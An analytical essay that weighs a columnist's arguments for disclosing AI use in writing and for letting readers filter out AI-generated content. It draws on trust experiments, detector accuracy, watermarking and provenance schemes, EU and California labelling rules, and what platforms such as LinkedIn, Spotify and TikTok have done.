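Existing norms are narrower than Elgan's. ICMJE treats spell-checking with AI as generally acceptable and is more concerned about generated content. Amazon asks about AI-generated text but not AI-assisted text, and it does not pass the answer on to readers. Emory University's *When & How to Disclose AI Use* does not always require public disclosure if a human has reviewed and approved the final version. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosures Are Key to Customer Trust*, Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW argues that customers would seldom read disclosures on every product,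 just as they seldom read privacy statements. Hoffmann was writing about companies, but people would probably also ignore a line about AI under every text message.

Elgan follows his own rule in some detail. At the end of the "deception mode" column, he discloses that he checked facts with Gemini 3 Pro, through Kagi's assistant, and with two search engines. He wrote in Lex, a word processor with AI tools, and used those tools afterwards to find typos and suggest word changes. The podcast's notes are similar:

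| Tool | Task | What the hosts did with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, through Kagi | Keywords from the transcript | Used most of them |
| Chatbots, through Kagi | Topics to link to | Used some of them |
| Chatbots, through Kagi | First draft of the episode summary | Heavily edited it |
| Riverside's "Magic Audio" | Boosting and evening out the sound | Used it |

Listeners can learn from this that people chose the topics and did the talking, which a "made with AI" label would not reveal. The notes have become less exact, though. Until the end of March 2026 they named the model, such as Gemini Pro 3 or Claude 4.6 Opus, but since April they have mentioned only "a variety of AI chatbots". Nobody outside the show can check how heavily the hosts edited a draft.

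### Does disclosure protect trust?

Experiments suggest that disclosing AI use usually lowers trust, at least at first. In *The transparency dilemma*, published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments in which people judged professors, job applicants, analysts, designers and investment funds. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed that they had used AI than in those who didn't disclose it. For example, students' trust fell by 16% when a professor admitted to using AI for grading, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by about 20%.

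The penalty for disclosing AI use remained even when the disclosure was worded more softly or was compulsory. It was smaller among people who liked technology. Schilke and Reimann think the penalty arises because people see using AI as a less legitimate way to do the job.

JAMA, the American medical journal, has updated its rules on AI. RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, reports that very few authors disclose AI use and that some don't because they fear biased reviews. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) warns editors that authors may not disclose it even when asked.

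Elgan's best reply is that, in the same experiments, trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. Whether disclosure preserves more trust than silence therefore depends on the chance of getting caught. If, to use invented numbers, disclosure lowered trust by 10 points and exposure lowered it by 15, an author who cares only about being trusted should disclose when the chance of exposure is above two in three. That chance is surely far lower for a single email. It is higher for a published author, and exposure may do much more damage than the experiments measured, because readers may start to doubt everything else the author has written. The horror novelist lost a publishing deal when Hachette cancelled the book on suspicion of AI use.

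The experiments also measured how much people trusted someone, not whether that trust was justified. If clients would trust a designer less after learning how the work was done, a designer who stays silent keeps their trust only by keeping them ignorant. Elgan could accept all of the study's results and still say that people should disclose, but he would have to stop promising that disclosure will make others trust them more.

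### Does it matter who wrote it?

A more basic objection is that AI authorship doesn't make an argument wrong. If a resident sends the council a good argument against a new parking rule, it is still good even if a chatbot wrote every word. Disclosing the chatbot's role could do harm by giving councillors an excuse to ignore the argument.

This is correct for anything the reader can check, but readers have to take much of what people write on trust. "I have worked with Ana for five years and would hire her again" is useful because someone who knows Ana is vouching for her. If a chatbot produced the sentence from her job title, it gives no evidence about Ana. Apologies and eyewitness accounts also depend on who wrote them. Knowing who or what wrote a text also helps readers decide how carefully to check it. RheumNow reports that medical editors are seeing more AI-generated submissions that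 cite nonexistent studies, and a reviewer who knew AI had been used would look up the references first.

Some people have reasons unrelated to accuracy for wanting to know whether a journalist used AI. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *How transparent should I be about AI*, a columnist who calls the creation of AI "a brazen theft of intellectual property" argues that journalists who use it anyway should at least be open about it. A reader who also considers AI theft would have reason to want that disclosure even if every fact in the article is right.

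These reasons support a narrower rule than "always disclose". Disclosure matters most when a reader relies on the author's word, experience or feelings, and when AI supplied the substance. It matters little when AI only corrected punctuation. A narrower rule would also mean fewer disclosures, so readers would be less likely to learn to ignore them. But authors would have to decide for themselves which uses count, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to decide that theirs don't.

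## Should readers be able to switch AI content off?

Readers should be able to hide AI content, but no website can yet offer a switch that works reliably. Detectors make mistakes, people don't always admit to using AI, and most of the AI content already online has no watermark or provenance record. Even so, several platforms have introduced partial filters since Elgan called for them in September 2025. Better filters should become possible under a European rule that requires AI output to be marked, which has covered older generators as well as new ones since 2 December 2026.

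### The proposal

Elgan wants users of content websites to ask for tools that block AI content. He wants the companies to prioritize identifying it and let each person decide whether to see it. In Computerworld, he wrote that this "should suit everyone", because people who like AI content would keep full access to it and everyone else could still find human work.

The proposal is much milder than a ban, since one reader's choice doesn't affect other readers' feeds. Still, people who make AI videos would lose viewers, and so would human authors whose work the filter hid by mistake. The effect would also depend heavily on the default setting. If a site showed AI content by default, most people would probably never turn it off. Hiding it by default would be closer to a ban.

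A switch would make human work easier to find but wouldn't necessarily earn its creators money. Someone who hides AI posts on a social network may still read Google's summaries instead of visiting the sites they draw on. The Washington Post's *Try these hidden ‘NOPE’ buttons to stop AI content* explains how to hide AI material in Google and DuckDuckGo searches. Those settings do more than a filter on posts would to address the loss of visitors Elgan describes in his Google column.

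### Three kinds of company

In "AI sloppers and stoppers", Elgan sorts companies into those that embrace AI content, those that reject it and those that let users choose. The examples below come from Okoone's *A universal toggle for AI-generated content should be standard on content platforms*, which appears to be an uncredited rewrite of the column from December 2025.

| Approach | Examples |
|---|---|
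| Embrace | Meta, YouTube, Substack, LinkedIn, Reddit, X, Snapchat |
| Reject | diVine (a revival of the video app Vine), Wired, the BBC, Dotdash Meredith, Polygon |
| Offer a choice | Spotify, Pinterest, DuckDuckGo, Kagi |

Two companies appear in more than one group. TikTok lets AI content circulate freely but has a slider that reduces it, and Medium restricts AI writing only behind its paywall. FutureParty sorted platforms similarly and put YouTube's short videos in the middle, because YouTube has AI features but also acts against repetitive content.

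Spotify is an odd example of user choice because it labels AI songs, bans deepfake vocals and removes spam on its listeners' behalf. ETCentric's *TikTok Testing User-Controlled Feed Filter for GenAI Content* therefore groups it with diVine as a company that filters the whole system. Kagi fits Elgan's description better, though his son works there.

### How a website could identify AI content

A switch can hide only what the website has identified, and there are four main ways to do that.

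An AI detector compares a text with patterns from large collections of human and machine writing, then estimates the probability that AI wrote it. The website has to choose the probability above which it hides a text, and lowering that cut-off hides more AI work but also more human work. The best detectors do well on ordinary prose. In a 2025 study, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that one of them, Pangram, had error rates close to zero on medium and long passages. But Indicator reported in June 2026 that Pangram often misjudged chatbot text written in rhyme. In August, Indicator found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

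Detectors' mistakes also affect some writers more than others. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Those detectors are now out of date, but the problem persists. In *Businesses are declaring war on AI slop*, Birchall (2026) interviewed Ivana Bartoletti, chief privacy officer of the technology company Wipro, whose work detectors frequently flag as machine-made. She is not a native English speaker and writes in short, structured sentences. Other software helps AI text escape detection by adding human-like mistakes.

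Asking creators to declare their use of AI is cheaper. YouTube, for example, requires uploaders to disclose AI content. A declaration can reveal uses of AI that no software could find, such as a plot that a novelist got from a chatbot. But people with something to hide can say nothing, and plenty of AI videos seemed to escape the platforms' labels, according to The Star's *Online platforms offer filtering to fight AI slop* (2026). An honest author can also make a false declaration by mistake. Mia Ballard, whose horror novel *Shy Girl* Hachette cancelled, denied using AI directly and said an editor had put machine-written passages into an early draft. If she is right, she could have sincerely declared the draft human-made before she found out.

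A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a chatbot's choice of words. A chatbot writes by repeatedly choosing from several plausible next words. In one common design, a secret key marks about half of the possible words at each step as favored, and the chatbot picks those slightly more often than it otherwise would. Anyone with the key can count them. As an illustration, imagine that a chatbot picks favored words 60% of the time and human writers, who don't know the key, pick them 50% of the time:

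- In 200 words, the chatbot would use about 120 favored words. Only about one human text in 350 would have that many by chance.
- In 20 words, it would use about 12, and so would roughly one human text in four.

This is why watermarks work poorly on short posts. Watermarking also harms the quality of very short texts the most, according to a co-chair of the group that drafted the EU's code on marking AI content. The code sets a threshold of roughly 150 words. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic will watermark the text of future Claude models. The mark will indicate how likely Claude was to have been involved, but won't identify the user. Other developers will use their own watermarks, so a website would have to check for each one. A person can also weaken a watermark by having a second program reword the text, or avoid it by running a downloadable model without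 one.

A provenance record is signed information about how a file was made. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or AI generator computes a digital fingerprint of the file, adds a note of how it made the file, and signs both. Anyone can then check the signature and recompute the fingerprint. If someone has altered the file without updating the record, the two fingerprints won't match.

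However, a screenshot does not keep the record, and some websites strip it from uploaded files, so a missing record is little evidence of whether a picture is real. A valid record shows who signed the file but cannot show whether the scene was staged. Platforms also have to read the marks and act on them. An Indicator audit of three AI generators and five social media platforms in March 2026 found multiple gaps in labelling.

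One filter works by date, so it doesn't have to identify AI content. Frost's *Slop Evader* describes a browser extension by Tega Brain that returns only search results from before 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. It is good for looking up an old recipe but useless for news, and it hides everything people have written since.

### How many human works would a filter hide?

The harm a filter does depends on how common AI content is, as with people judging deepfakes. The table shows one filter applied to 1,000 articles in two settings. The filter hides 90% of AI articles and wrongly hides 4% of human ones. Both rates are invented, though the 4% is similar to the false-alarm rate of Graphite's first detector on articles from before ChatGPT.

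| | Half are AI-made | 5% are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles hidden | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
| Human articles hidden | 20 of 500 | 38 of 950 |
| Human share of everything hidden | 4% | 46% |
| AI articles still visible | 50 | 5 |

When half the articles are AI-made, the filter hides 450 of them along with 20 human ones, which many people would accept. When only 5% are AI-made, it hides almost as many human articles as AI ones, and the reader had little to complain about anyway. Elgan's switch would therefore be most useful on sites that already have a lot of AI content, such as LinkedIn, and could easily do more harm than good on a well-edited magazine's site.

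The 38 human articles would probably come disproportionately from certain authors, because a detector that misjudges someone's style tends to misjudge everything they write. A few people could therefore disappear from the feeds of all readers who use the switch. A website could limit the damage by setting a stricter cut-off, letting authors appeal, or collapsing suspected AI articles behind a notice instead of removing them. A cut-off with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would hide only about five of the 950 human articles, though it would probably also miss more of the AI ones.

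### Where AI-assisted work should fall

An on-off switch has to treat AI-assisted work as either AI content or not. Bartoletti asks whether something 5% AI-generated is acceptable, and whether something 50% AI-generated is. By Ahrefs' figures, a switch that hid every new page with any AI text would remove about 74 in 100, while one that hid only pages written entirely by AI would remove two or three.

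A strict switch might hide even Elgan's columns, because he checks his wording with AI tools. He presumably doesn't want readers to block him for that, which suggests a switch should leave lightly assisted work visible. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts AI tools that do standard editing from its marking rule.

A reasonable default would be to hide work only when AI produced most of it, perhaps with a stricter setting for readers who want one. This would still be hard to apply. One person might write an article using only a chatbot's ideas, while a scientist might have a chatbot turn their own rough notes into fluent English. A detector would probably pass the first article and flag the second.

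### What platforms have done

Platforms have done more than many people expected in 2025, although few offer the full switch that Elgan wants.

- DuckDuckGo lets people exclude AI images from its search results.
- Kagi shows an AI slop score in its search results and plans to improve it with feedback from users.
- Pinterest added a filter in October 2025. According to EMARKETER, users can set how much AI content they see in particular categories.
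- TikTok's slider reduces the amount of AI content in a user's main feed but, according to Okoone, doesn't remove it completely.
- YouTube requires labels and has banned numerous slop channels. It had no real filter as of June 2026, according to a summary of an article in The Verge by the news site AInauten, *Let us filter AI slop, you cowards*.
- Substack, which Okoone listed among the companies that embrace AI, announced in July 2026 that readers could scan posts and comments with Pangram.

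LinkedIn has changed course most clearly. In July 2026, Pangram flagged more than 40% of LinkedIn's long-form posts as entirely AI-generated. That month LinkedIn announced a button marked "seems like AI slop", and more than a million people clicked it in its first two weeks (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). LinkedIn also said it would replace a tool that rewrote users' posts with one that only proofreads them. Views of content that LinkedIn's own classifier labelled as slop fell by 40% in a few weeks, though some of that fall could be AI posts that the classifier no longer catches.

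Spotify removed 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs within 12 months, according to Rogelberg. It can spot a thousand near-identical uploads without knowing whether a person or a machine made them. Filtering out bulk and duplicate uploads is a good way to deal with volume, and it is much less likely to punish someone for an unusual style.

Other companies still promote AI content. Meta has built Vibes, a feed of AI videos, into the app for its smart glasses, and X has added its chatbot Grok to much of its service. Companies that earn money from every view have little reason to help people see less of it. But slop can also drive users away. The link-sharing site Digg closed its app and laid off staff in March 2026 after bots overran it.

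Even people who use every available setting will see some AI content. Henry Ajder, who has studied deepfakes since 2018, told Sentinel Colorado that removing it from all of one's feeds is "incredibly difficult" and compared AI content to the smog of the industrial revolution.

### Labelling laws

Elgan addresses his proposal to users and companies and does not ask legislators to require a switch, though he does want a law on chatbots that seem human. His switch most needs a dependable way to identify AI content, and laws requiring AI content to be marked could provide one.

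Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice calls for several layers of marking, which helps when someone removes one of them (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

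People and businesses that use the generators have a separate duty to visibly disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to the law firm Cobalt. The duty for text doesn't apply if a person reviews the text before publication and takes editorial responsibility for it. Under European law, a newspaper could therefore publish an article with an invisible watermark and no visible label, and a switch that relied on watermarks would hide it.

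The marking rule has other gaps. It exempts source code and very short strings of text, according to the European Commission, and nobody has to mark content that was already circulating before August. The Act also does not require websites to offer a switch, so platforms can decide whether to let readers filter by the marks.

California's AI Transparency Act could help people filter AI videos but not articles, because it covers images, video and audio but not text. Under a 2025 amendment, companies with large AI generators have had to embed hidden marks and offer a free detection tool since 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data in files.

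### Is there a public backlash?

Elgan believes the public is turning against AI content, but the signs in October 2025 were mixed. Newton (2025) wrote in *How platforms are handling the slop backlash* that some AI insiders were tiring of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but it was still the top free app in the American App Store two weeks after its release. That month, an expert told Michigan Public (2025) that social media companies were unlikely to crack down on AI video. YouTube's bans suggest the expert was too pessimistic.

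By March 2026, Elgan had many more examples. *The ‘AI slop’ backlash kills Sora* reports that San Diego's Comic-Con had banned AI comics, the platform GlobalComix had removed them, and many public libraries were writing policies to keep out books with AI-generated content. It also says that J.Crew and Coca-Cola had damaged their reputations with AI advertising. These examples show that many institutions oppose AI content, but they are weaker evidence of what ordinary viewers want. One even suggests that some viewers like it. A TikTok account that published an AI reality show about talking fruit drew millions of followers and then disappeared after criticism, but hundreds of copycat accounts took its place, probably because their creators thought people wanted to watch.

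Sora's closure is also weak evidence of a backlash, since OpenAI and its critics mostly gave other reasons for it. Soon after the app launched, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* that he doubted it would last, partly because it was so expensive to run. According to 404 Media, closing Sora also ended a $1 billion deal with Disney before the public had made any videos with Disney's characters. OpenAI probably wouldn't have given up the deal over bad publicity alone.

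Elgan and Tubefilter (2026) both suspect that Sora failed because people were sick of slop. But Sora's early success came partly from clever marketing and new technology, as Barrington and Farid note, and interest in a novelty often fades. If disgust with slop had caused the failure, rival video generators should have lost users too, though Elgan gives no figures for them.

Surveys support him better. Birchall cites one in which 70% of people were uncomfortable with AI-generated media and another in which 53% of consumers distrusted AI search results. EMARKETER reports a Hub Research survey in which 63% of American teenagers and adults thought humans were better than AI at making music.

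People's behaviour is less clear. The million people who clicked LinkedIn's button are less than 0.1% of its 1.3 billion registered users, although many of those accounts are surely inactive and the button was only two weeks old. AI videos attract large audiences and advertising money, but perhaps many viewers don't realise the videos are AI-generated. According to Uuk, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. If so, accurate labels would reduce the audience for AI content even among people who never used a switch.

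### The case for AI content

Some people enjoy content they know is AI-generated. Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (2025) features Mark Lawrence I Garilao, who uses generative AI to make YouTube videos about an adventurous kitten. Someone who has a story but can't afford animators can now make a cartoon, and a child who laughs at it isn't harmed by how it was made. Scientific American accepts that most AI content is slop but warns that people who dismiss all of it will miss the minority worth keeping.

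Mel Morris, who runs the AI research company Corpora.ai, makes a point related to Birchall's. Many businesses use chatbots to draft their websites, Morris says, and a filter that treated all those sites as slop would hide plenty of accurate information. Thurrott's *From the Editor's Desk* goes much further, arguing that human error is a far worse problem than AI slop, with the Titanic and Chernobyl among its examples. Such errors may be a reason to automate ships and power stations, but not to want more AI-written articles.

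Simon Willison, a developer quoted in Scientific American, uses the word "slop" only for AI content that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". A switch can at least record whether the viewer asked for a video, though a detector can't measure how much thought went into it. By Willison's definition, Garilao's kitten could be slop in one person's feed and a welcome cartoon in another's, which is a good argument for letting each of them choose.
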